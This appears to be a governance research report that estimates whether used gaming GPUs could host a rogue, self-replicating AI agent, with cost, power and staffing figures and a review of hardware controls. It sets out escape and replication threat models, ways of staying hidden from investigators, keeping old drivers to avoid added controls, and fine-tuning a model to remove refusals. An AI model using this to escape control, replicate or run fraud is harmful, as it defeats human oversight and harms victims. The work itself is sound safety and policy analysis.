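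Qwen scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 6% on version 4.0. The newer tasks could be much harder, Alibaba could have tuned the model to the older ones, or both. Difficulty must explain some of the drop, since even the best model scored only 67% on version 4.0. But Nanbeige4.3-33B, which is only slightly larger than Qwen, scored five times as high on that version. A buyer who judged one-card models by a single benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for the job.

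Scores from different versions of the index also can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 52 on the older version 4.1.1, well above the median of 9 for similar open models. The model's later score of 20 comes from a different set of tests. Without version 5 scores for older frontier models, the 38-point gap can't be reliably converted into months.

Mixture-of-experts models that fit on one card are faster but usually less able than dense models that take up the same memory. Artificial Analysis reported in December 2026 that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a Chinese model with 2.77 billion of its 15 billion parameters active, scored 11. K2 Horizon MoVA, with 36 billion parameters and about 4 billion active, scored 14 despite needing more memory than Qwen3.8-27B. Epoch AI's study had described the same trade-off.

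Inkling 2 Mini, another small mixture-of-experts model, writes about 200 tokens a second on two older RTX 3090 cards, according to Botmonster Tech's blog post *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). It beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, but it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test on real coding work, where it read the code without editing any files. This is only one test, reported by a blog, but the failure would matter a great deal in an agent working without supervision.

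Small models also generate a lot of text to get their results. Qwen3.8-27B used an average of 110,000 output tokens per task on the new index, and Nanbeige4.3-33B used 158,000. At the RTX 4090's theoretical speed of 75 tokens a second, Qwen would take about 24 minutes for an average task. Because a 24 GB card holds only 64,000 tokens at a time, the agent would have to discard or summarise earlier material during long jobs, and could lose the record of what it had already done.

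### The gap for open-weight models of any size

The most commonly quoted gaps between open and closed models are shorter, but they describe the largest open models, which don't fit on one card. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

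In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and a simpler method, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Like Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, as 송 (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree, so a buyer would need the same 59 cards to run a model about three months behind the frontier.

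Even for the large models, the gap between open and closed models depends on the tests. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5, which has more private tests, the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12.

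Hacking ability is especially relevant because a rogue agent might use it to steal money or computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. The best open model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, can still do real damage. In another Epoch AI study, it turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

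The new index gives a rough idea of what extra memory buys. The table counts only weights at exactly 4 bits.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | 24 GB cards needed for the weights | Score on index version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 7.5 GB | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | 1 | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 16.5 GB | 1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 276 GB | 12 | 33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | 59 | 46 |

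### What a rogue agent would lose on these cards

Suppose a leading closed model escapes and keeps running as the same model. Developers don't usually publish the sizes of such models, but one as large as Kimi K3 would need about 60 gaming cards or several shared-memory desktops for each copy. It would keep its knowledge and whatever goals it had, and would mainly lose speed and the ability to run as many copies.

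Slow hardware can also make a model less capable, because models do better when they have time to reason at length. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, where it cost a tenth as much per task. A similar model on slow, improvised hardware might have to do urgent tasks at close to the lowest setting. It would still score well above 20, the highest score for models that run on one card. It could also compress its own weights to fit on fewer cards, with an unknown loss of quality.

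The escaped model could instead hand the work to a smaller open model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which is free to download under a licence that allows almost any use. Each copy would need only one card, so the operation could grow one card at a time. The smaller model would be much less capable, failing about half of routine business workflows and most of the harder command-line and coding tasks.

A large model that hands over to a small one also gives up some control over what happens next. The small model was trained differently, so there is no reason to expect it to share the larger one's goals. The larger model could leave written instructions or train the small one further on examples of its own behaviour, but the small model might still refuse, misunderstand or drift from the plan. The original agent would not really have survived, though that might make little difference to the operation's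 victims if the small model followed instructions to steal from them.

An agent built on a small open model can run on a gaming card without losing capability. Someone could set it up there deliberately, so it would not have to escape from a lab. But it would be less capable than the frontier models people usually have in mind when they discuss rogue AI.

An agent could also combine models, with one slow copy of a large model making plans and checking results while small models on single cards do the routine work. Or it could hand over to a mid-sized model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which needs only about a dozen cards or one large Mac. Its score of 33 is halfway between Qwen's 20 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46.

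It is still uncertain whether a one-card model is capable enough to keep itself running. The benchmarks test it on defined tasks and stop when each one is over, whereas a rogue agent would have to choose its own tasks and deal with the consequences of its mistakes. With a 53% chance of success on each workflow and no retries, it would complete three in a row only about 15% of the time. It could redo many kinds of failed work with little loss, but not after paying the wrong account or wiping its own disk. Based on the late-2026 results, a one-card model could plausibly run a narrow, repetitive fraud with a human accomplice to fix its errors. It would probably struggle to manage money, machines and people for months by itself.

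## How large an operation bought cards could support

One agent needs one or two cards, but fraud or hacking at scale takes many agents. Suppose each agent gets two 24 GB cards in the same machine. A model such as Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits, which leaves 30 GB for working memory. A thousand agents then need 2,000 cards, and whether a buyer can find them depends on how many capable cards come up for sale each year.

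Used cards change hands on auction sites, forums and classified pages, and no public total covers them all. A rough rule is

share of the stock resold each year = average resales per card ÷ years in use

so if half of all cards are resold once and a card stays in use for five years, a tenth of the stock changes hands each year. That is plausible for expensive cards, which are worth the trouble of selling. The rate may be lower at the moment, because gamers have had no new products to upgrade to. If only a quarter of cards are ever resold, the rate is 5% and every percentage below doubles.

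| Cards in use with 24 GB or more | Resold each year at 10% | Share needed for 1,000 copies | Share needed for 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (low estimate) | 200,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 5 million (middle estimate) | 500,000 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 8 million (from Steam's July 2026 memory figures) | 800,000 | 0.25% | 25% |

### A thousand copies

Nobody would notice 2,000 extra purchases in a market of this size. Over six months, that is about 11 cards a day, which a few buyers in several cities could handle.

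A used RTX 3090 cost roughly $800 in late 2025, and memory prices have risen since, so $1,000 is a reasonable estimate. An RTX 4090 costs perhaps twice as much. At that estimate, 2,000 RTX 3090s would cost $2 million and fill 500 machines with four cards each. Assuming the other parts cost $1,500 per machine, the total hardware cost would be $2.75 million.

A 3090 draws up to 350 watts. Each copy runs on two cards and needs another 100 watts for its share of the rest of the machine, so 1,000 copies would draw 0.8 megawatts. Running them for a year would take about 7,000 megawatt-hours, which costs $1.05 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. One small industrial unit could supply that much power, as could about 80 houses if each had 10 kilowatts to spare.

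If the hardware lasts three years, each copy costs about $5.40 a day, or 23 cents an hour, before rent and wages. An agent that can earn money at all should cover that easily, but it would be harder for a model that fails half of routine workflows and sometimes pays the wrong account.

A copy running at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day. Qwen3.8-27B uses an average of 110,000 tokens per benchmark task, so one copy could attempt about 39 tasks a day, and a thousand copies about 39,000. These figures leave out the time a copy spends reading documents and waiting for websites.

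These estimates also assume that each copy works on one text at a time. If a copy works on several at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. With 30 GB of working memory, two cards could hold about five texts of 64,000 tokens each, and total output might approach five times the figure above. A thousand copies could therefore work on 5,000 tasks at once.

The number of copies falls sharply if the agent insists on a better model.

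| Model at 4 bits | Cards per copy, for weights only | Copies on 2,000 cards | Copies on 200,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, with room for long texts | 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12 | 166 | about 16,700 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59 | 33 | about 3,400 |

The same money would thus buy enough cards to run 33 copies of an escaped frontier model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, or somewhat fewer once working memory is counted.

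The connections between machines matter only for the larger models. Qwen runs on two cards in one computer, so it needs no network, and separate copies exchange only messages. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be spread across 15 four-card machines. If each machine holds a block of consecutive layers, it sends the next machine one list of numbers per token, typically about 7,000 long, or 14 kilobytes, in large open models. Ordinary gigabit Ethernet could carry nearly 9,000 such lists a second, far more than the cards could produce.

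Delay is a bigger problem than capacity if the machines are in different buildings. If each hop between houses takes 30 milliseconds, the 14 hops between 15 machines add 420 milliseconds to every token, so the model would generate a single text at fewer than three tokens a second. A copy of a very large model would therefore have to stay in one building, where its machines could draw 24 kilowatts at full load, more than most houses can supply continuously. An operation that runs small models can put far fewer machines in each building.

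### A hundred thousand copies

An operation 100 times larger would need 200,000 cards costing $200 million, other parts costing $75 million, and 80 megawatts of power, with electricity costing $105 million a year. Buying that many cards would push their price above $1,000. On the middle estimate of the stock, the agent would be trying to buy two of every five capable used cards sold in a year. It would have to outbid gamers and people who run AI at home, though higher prices would also lead some owners to sell cards they had meant to keep. If the average price doubled, the cards alone would cost $400 million.

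Jon Peddie Research estimated that cryptocurrency miners and speculators bought about 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards in the first quarter of 2021. That was around a quarter of all those sold, and three and a half times as many as this operation would need in total. Shops ran out, and resale prices rose far above list price. But the miners could buy any card that mined profitably, whereas the agent needs cards with at least 24 GB of memory, and the miners didn't need to hide what they were doing.

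Limited supply alone would slow an operation of this size but not stop it. An agent could spread its purchases of 200,000 cards over four years, which would take about 10% of each year's resale on the middle estimate and might raise prices only modestly. It could also buy new RTX 5090s, which have no usable controls either, for as long as shops sell them.

Staff are harder to hide. If one person can install and look after 50 machines, a thousand copies need ten people and 100,000 copies need a thousand. If each person has a 1% chance per year of going to the police or being caught, the small operation has about a 10% chance of losing someone each year, and the large one would lose ten people a year on average.

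Arrests alone may do limited damage, because if each person knows only about their own 50 machines, ten arrests would remove 1% of the operation's copies. The greater danger is that investigators will learn what to look for from the seized machines, which contain the model, its instructions and payment records, and will find the next site faster. Sites that share a payment method or a software flaw could all be lost at once. Detection through electricity use or network traffic would add to the risk.

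At 1,000 copies, the agent is limited mainly by whether it can earn a few million dollars and recruit ten people. By 100,000 copies, its purchases affect card prices, it employs as many people as a medium-sized company, and it regularly creates leads for the police. Staying hidden becomes harder than finding cards somewhere between these two scales, probably at several thousand copies for a small model.

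### The whole stock against the world's data centres

Comparing gaming cards with data centres requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates a chip's rating in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit rates. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so the common high-memory cards rate as follows.

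| Card | Dense 8-bit operations a second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 838 trillion | 0.42 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 661 trillion | 0.33 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 284 trillion | 0.14 |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX | 123 trillion | 0.06 |

A fair guess is that the mix of cards in use averages 0.25 H100-equivalents per card. The middle estimate of 5 million cards then comes to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The low estimate of 2 million cards comes to 0.5 million, and the high estimate of 10 million comes to 2.5 million.

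Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. All the capable gaming cards together therefore had about 6% as much computing power as the AI chips sold, or 8% to 10% as much as those in use.

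METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication put retail gaming GPUs at about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but in both, gaming cards are a small share of the total, and that share is shrinking fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, sales in 2026 would add another 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. The gaming stock would be a little over 2% of that.

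Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips probably have more computing power than all the world's capable gaming cards combined.

Peak arithmetic is a crude measure of how well hardware runs an agent, because memory matters at least as much. A 4090 has 30% of an H100's memory capacity and 30% of its memory speed, which is about in line with its H100-equivalent rating. The 3090 does better relative to its rating, because its memory is nearly as fast as the 4090's. Newer data-centre systems have also improved in ways that H100-equivalents don't measure. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Gaming cards have therefore probably fallen further behind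 than their H100-equivalent ratings show.

Consumer cards also use more electricity than data-centre chips for the same nominal computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted just over 15 million H100-equivalents at an earlier date and estimated that the chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and buildings. That is about 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Providing the same nominal computing power takes about 1,350 watts with 4090s and about 2,450 watts with 3090s. At the same electricity rate, a rogue operation using old cards would pay two to four times as much for electricity as a data centre.

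The larger operation's 200,000 cards would come to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million by then, 34 times as many. Even an operation large enough to strain the used-card market would therefore be much smaller than a leading lab, but 100,000 agents working around the clock could still do a great deal of harm.

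### Whether anyone could keep a rogue agent from growing

In a 2024 analysis, METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying false invoices, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could get chips through shell companies or buy gaming cards at retail, and hide them in many small clusters. At the costs worked out above, revenue of $300 million would cover the $275 million of hardware for 100,000 copies if card prices held, but not the first year's electricity as well.

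The analysis described what competent agents could do, but METR has been more doubtful about how soon agents would be that competent. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR still named rogue replication as one of its two key threats, alongside AI that greatly speeds up AI research. But it considered it very unlikely that agents developed over the following six months would replicate this way on current trends. Its most pessimistic projection was that by April 2026 a model would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. METR expected some tasks to remain beyond a model at that level, including setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails, which anyone running 2,000 second-hand cards would need.

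The period covered by that forecast has now ended, and METR's main published assessments of rogue AI in 2026 cover a different setting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant size from an active company investigation or keep it running through a high-priority attempt to shut it down. They were also noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering.

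These findings don't show that agents on purchased cards would be caught, because a company can search its own servers much more easily than other people's property. They do suggest that agents in early 2026 lacked the skills to hide a large operation. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its next major review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was about automated AI research. METR has thus recently focused more on what AI does inside the labs, but it has not withdrawn its view that there is no decisive barrier to replication outside them.

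People in the field had argued over the supply of chips before METR published its analysis. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that the threat was getting too little discussion. Segerie argued that exponential growth could begin once an agent can earn the hourly price of a cloud GPU, which the post puts at $1 for illustration. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, replied that such agents would live at the fringes of society and fight constant attempts to shut them down. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop their crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power, and that more copies would make them easier to detect.

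Hjalmar Wijk of METR disagreed about the chips, pointing out that large numbers of untracked GPUs, including RTX 4090s and H100s, were spread around the world. Agents could get them by recruiting people to buy them in shops, taking deliveries through intermediaries or setting up fake AI start-ups. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated 4090s, other countries might not. Agents could then split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate every cell of an insurgency or hacking network.

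The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different purchases. Ngo's position is stronger for cloud computing and new servers, where a company takes the payment and can refuse it, though another commenter mentioned having just rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. Buying a used gaming card takes only a person with cash. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven earlier frontier models on the separate skills that replication requires. The models were good at ordering cloud servers and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity-check test completely. AISI concluded that they would have trouble using ordinary banks without human help. Buying hardware already requires a human to plug in the cards, and the same person could open the bank account.

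Wijk also conceded that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would get worse as newer, better chips came under closer control. Wijk did not claim that they could get 5% of all GPUs. The figures above support this caution for gaming cards. Five per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 is 1 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million average high-memory cards, which is four-fifths of the middle estimate of the stock. Five per cent of the projected total for the end of 2026 would take more than 10 million cards, which is more than twice that estimate.

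The remaining disagreement is about how much a small surviving population matters. Ngo argued that to stay relevant, rogue agents would have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far less hardware. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research largely accepted this but worried that if the labs deliberately slowed down, the rogue agents would not, and might catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on a large slowdown could also agree to throttle the agents. Greenblatt thought that completely cutting them off might be considerably harder than the slowdown. Used cards support Greenblatt's point, since a slowdown involves a few companies with enormous data centres, while cutting off the agents would mean reaching millions of private owners.

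### Whether the cards could train better models

Catching up would require training, and a common objection to worrying about gaming cards is that they can't do it. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips computes changes to the model from its own batch of text, and the groups average those changes before the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the changes take up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours to send them once, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

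Newer methods get around much of this delay. Each group trains by itself for many steps and then sends only a compressed summary of what has changed. Several projects have used methods of this kind, or related ones, to train models over the internet:

- In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' machines around the world generated attempts at problems, and a central group of chips used the results to improve an existing model.
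- Later in 2025 Pluralis Research opened a training run for a model with 7.5 billion parameters to anyone with a 16 GB card. It split the model itself among the participants, so nobody needed enough memory for all of it.
- In March 2026 the Covenant project reported training a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants who could join without permission.

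Participants in Covenant, the largest of these runs, contributed servers with data-centre accelerators rather than gaming cards. Each server could hold the whole model and had fast internal links. Training takes much more memory than running a model, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, so a working copy of a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150 GB. Holding that much would take 48 gaming cards in 12 machines, exchanging data over a much slower network. The Pluralis run is closer to a rogue agent's situation, but its model was about a tenth the size of Covenant's.

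The arithmetic alone is less discouraging. A standard estimate for training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Covenant's model. If an RTX 4090 sustained 50 trillion useful operations a second, about 30% of its peak at the usual training precision, 2,000 of them would take 55 days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Reaching that level would take the same cards about 32 years. With 200,000 cards it would take four months in theory, but only if they kept up that rate over slow connections and did nothing else, including earning the money for their electricity.

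So the objection holds for frontier training, at least by any operation small enough to stay hidden, but not for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a limited set of examples. A widely used method stores the original weights at 4 bits each, leaves them unchanged, and trains a small set of added numbers, so a 27-billion-parameter model can fit on one 24 GB card if the texts are short. By the same formula, training on 10 million tokens of examples would take a single 4090 about nine hours. An agent could fine-tune a downloaded model to make it better at a particular fraud or to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

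Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores, falls between the two. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which separate cards can do with little communication. INTELLECT-2 spread this part of the work around the world. A rogue operation with a thousand copies would generate many attempts through its ordinary business, and the money it received would serve as a clear score. It might improve steadily at what it already did, but this would not give it the general ability of a new frontier model.

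The agent can also keep up more cheaply by downloading a better open-weight model when a developer releases one and running it on the same cards, provided it fits in their memory. The developer pays for the training, and the operation stays only as far behind the frontier as open models of that size do. An agent could not count on each new model to share its goals, but someone who only wanted the fraud to continue could switch models in an afternoon.

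## Whether controls can be added to cards after sale

The estimates so far assume that the cards stay as they are. But a graphics card needs its maker's software to work, and the maker keeps updating that software for years. The claim that cards already in use "cannot be retrofitted" with controls after sale is true of only some parts of the card.

### From the silicon to the operating system

A control could sit in any of five layers. The table shows what a maker such as Nvidia or AMD could do at each layer after selling the card.

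| Layer | What the maker can change from a distance | What the owner must do | Controls it could support on a sold card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Nothing, except perhaps spare fuses | Swap the card for a new one | None |
| Firmware stored on the card | Publish a new version | Install it and not put the old one back | A basic operating licence, which also disables the card when it runs out |
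| Firmware loaded by the driver | Supply a new version with a driver | Install that driver and keep using it | The same, for as long as the owner uses that driver |
| Driver | Release a new version | Accept it | A rough location report, a licence check or a stop order |
| Operating system | Block old drivers, if the system is Windows | Stay on Windows and accept updates | None directly, but it can push owners to update the driver |

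Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists this as one drawback of building controls into hardware. It means that cards already sold cannot gain the security blocks Petrie proposed for disabling chips remotely.

A secret key is nearly as hard to add. Nvidia burns the H100's private key into fuses (tiny one-way switches) during production, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Some chips have spare fuses that firmware can set later, so a maker could perhaps send a key to a card already sold. But the key would have to pass through the owner's computer, and a chip with no secret of its own can't prove it isn't a program imitating one. An unwilling owner could therefore intercept the key and use it anywhere. This makes strong location verification impossible at every layer on a card without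 a protected key.

An operating licence requires a protected record of licences already used, though it doesn't require the card to hold a secret. It isn't publicly known whether gaming cards have a safe place to store that record.

The best place for a licence check on a sold card is the video BIOS, firmware in a small memory chip on the board, because it stays with the card when the owner sells it. Nvidia's cards check this firmware for the company's signature, so an owner can't easily substitute a version without the licence check. But someone would have to install the new firmware. In 2021, people who already had RTX 30 cards had to do this themselves to get a feature called Resizable BAR, as Wccftech reported. That feature made some games run faster, but a licence check would give owners no benefit. The card would also need a version counter to stop owners from reinstalling the old firmware.

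Recent cards also have small processors whose firmware comes with the driver. The driver copies this firmware onto the card at every start, and the card loses it when the power goes off. A maker could easily distribute a licence check this way, but an owner could avoid it by keeping an old driver, which contains the old firmware.

The driver is the easiest layer to change and to change back. Windows can install new drivers automatically. On Linux, the usual operating system for AI servers, the owner normally chooses the version, and Nvidia supplies part of its driver as source code. Nvidia's driver licence lets owners modify that part but forbids them to bypass any technical limit in the software. AMD's Linux driver is also largely open source. Owners can delete any check in code they can edit, so a lasting check would have to be in the signed firmware.

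Microsoft could help by making Windows block older graphics drivers, as it already does with some drivers that have known security flaws. This would not affect machines running Linux.

### Which cards have protected keys and attestation

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it is running. On Nvidia's GPUs it is part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list the supported GPUs as the Hopper generation (including the H100), the newer B200, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. The list includes no GeForce or desktop workstation cards.

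The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition comes closest to being one. It has 96 GB of memory and handles graphics as well as AI, and Nvidia's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* calls it the first "universal GPU" with confidential computing. But it has no fan and relies on a server's airflow for cooling. Nvidia also sells a Workstation Edition for desktop PCs, but that version is not on the list.

A recent chip generation doesn't guarantee support for confidential computing either. The DGX Spark, one of the shared-memory desktops that could run a mid-sized model, has a Blackwell GPU but lacks that support, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

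AMD appears in the release notes only as a processor maker, because the computer hosting the GPU needs either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Both protect virtual machines on server processors. AMD doesn't advertise an equivalent for its Radeon gaming cards.

Chips missing from a list of supported products may still have the necessary circuits. Nvidia uses the same basic chip design for the RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX PRO 6000, so the RTX 5090 may contain some of the same security hardware. If the factory also gave each chip a key, Nvidia might be able to switch the security features on with new firmware. This possibility doesn't extend to the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 because they belong to older generations.

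Nvidia has added security features through firmware before. It designed its Ampere generation without confidential computing, but its engineers found that the chips could protect data in part of their memory by reusing circuits meant for copy-protected films. Microsoft offered the result to selected cloud customers as a preview. It kept data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. Full protection required new hardware, which Nvidia introduced in the H100.

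Even the H100's security features don't record what the chip is used for. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that the chip has no tamper-proof log and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its activity counters. They tested a method that needs no trusted hardware. A server sends the GPU a fresh problem, such as multiplying two large matrices generated from a random number, and times the answer. If the answer takes too long, some of the card's capacity is probably busy with other work.

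This method could in principle work on a gaming card with no key. But Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indications of use, not proof. The card also has to keep solving problems for as long as the regulator wants assurance, which uses a lot of electricity. Above all, the owner has to connect the card to the server and let the card respond.

### Why an update reaches only willing owners

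Nvidia's driver licence lets the company choose whether to offer updates, but it doesn't require owners to install them. A driver that works today will normally keep working, so owners can avoid a control added in an update by using any earlier driver. For the RTX 3090, released in 2020, there are six years of such drivers.

A government could order Nvidia to put a licence check in every new driver. Many gamers would probably accept it, because new games often need recent drivers. A rogue agent that already has a model running can keep its old driver. But AI software eventually stops supporting old drivers, and a new open-weight model might need the newer software. An agent that is good at programming might be able to adapt the model to its old software, perhaps with some loss of speed.

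A GPU also needs no internet connection to do calculations. The agent's computers must communicate with the outside world to earn money, but they don't have to communicate with Nvidia. Nvidia's licence says that it collects details such as the GPU model when users install the driver, but this clause covers only Windows. Monfared and colleagues write that a vendor loses visibility into how a GPU is used once it has shipped.

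Cards in drawers and dealers' stockrooms would get no update until somebody plugged them in. If a rogue agent's accomplice buys one, that person chooses its firmware and driver.

### Firmware licences and enclosures for data-centre chips

Researchers are more hopeful about data-centre accelerators already in use, because these chips have better security hardware and sit together in buildings that an inspector can visit.

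Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add an operating licence to existing accelerators. A regulator could renew the licence only after auditors had seen evidence of how the owner was using the chips. This check would be harder to remove than one in ordinary software, but it would still be vulnerable to physical attack.

Petrie calls firmware the fastest way to deploy an off-switch backed by hardware, but warns that a sophisticated attacker could target a single point of failure. His design with thousands of security blocks is meant to address that weakness. A firmware licence might therefore restrain a company that wants to stay in business, but would be a poor defence against a state that had seized the chips.

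Another approach is to add hardware next to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a separate "guarantee processor" that checks how the owner is using the accelerator. It could plug into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card, which carries data to other machines. The owner could unplug it, so the designers would put both it and the accelerator inside a guarded enclosure.

The enclosure can be of two kinds, depending on what the regulator needs:

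- A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. This is enough to check how the owner has used the chips so far.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the accelerator when somebody tries to break in. A guarantee about future use needs this kind, because a visible break is little help once the owner has decided to ignore the rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could probably design and test one version of this system in under two years and then add it to existing chips. It also suggests putting a second processor, with its own private key, beside an existing chip to run location checks.

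In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also favour external devices for older hardware. They warn that AI chips with insecure built-in features may need replacing, while network taps and power sensors could be added to chips already installed. Both devices still need a lot of research, and the study covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

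These devices would suit gaming cards poorly even if every owner agreed to have one installed. A network tap inspects the data that chips send one another, but a card running a model by itself sends no such data. Enclosures would have to fit many different boards and coolers while letting out up to 350 watts of heat from an RTX 3090. If a technician needed an hour per card, installing devices on 5 million cards would take about 2,800 working years.

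The cost would also be harder to accept. Petrie and Aarne's rough threshold for a significant burden is a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% where regulations require it. On a $1,000 used card, 5% is $50, which is unlikely to pay for a tamper-responsive enclosure and a visit to install it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could spread the work over about 12,500 servers on one site. Each server would hold eight chips, each worth far more than a gaming card.

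### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to limit the use of its gaming cards for cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, people were buying the cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by having their computers solve puzzles. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at half speed.

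The limit relied on what a company spokesman called a "secure handshake between the driver, RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS". Notebookcheck reported this as the reason owners would be unable to remove the limit. The maker can build several layers that check one another into a new card because it controls all of them before the sale.

Nvidia said it was not slowing cards that people already owned, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

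The limit failed within three weeks of the card's launch on 25 February. Nvidia had released a test driver containing internal development code that switched the limit off in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, noted that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but TechSpot, in *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*, expected miners to have copies already.

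Smith told a reader in the comments that every driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limit until that mistake. Miners therefore had no older, unrestricted version to go back to. The maker of a card that has been on sale for years can't recreate that situation, because drivers without the control are already widely available.

In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060s and extended its Ethereum mining limit to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. The firmware on the new cards required a minimum driver version, which shut out drivers without the limit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). The change again applied only to newly made cards, which carried a "Lite Hash Rate" label. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, promised that it would not affect "cards already purchased".

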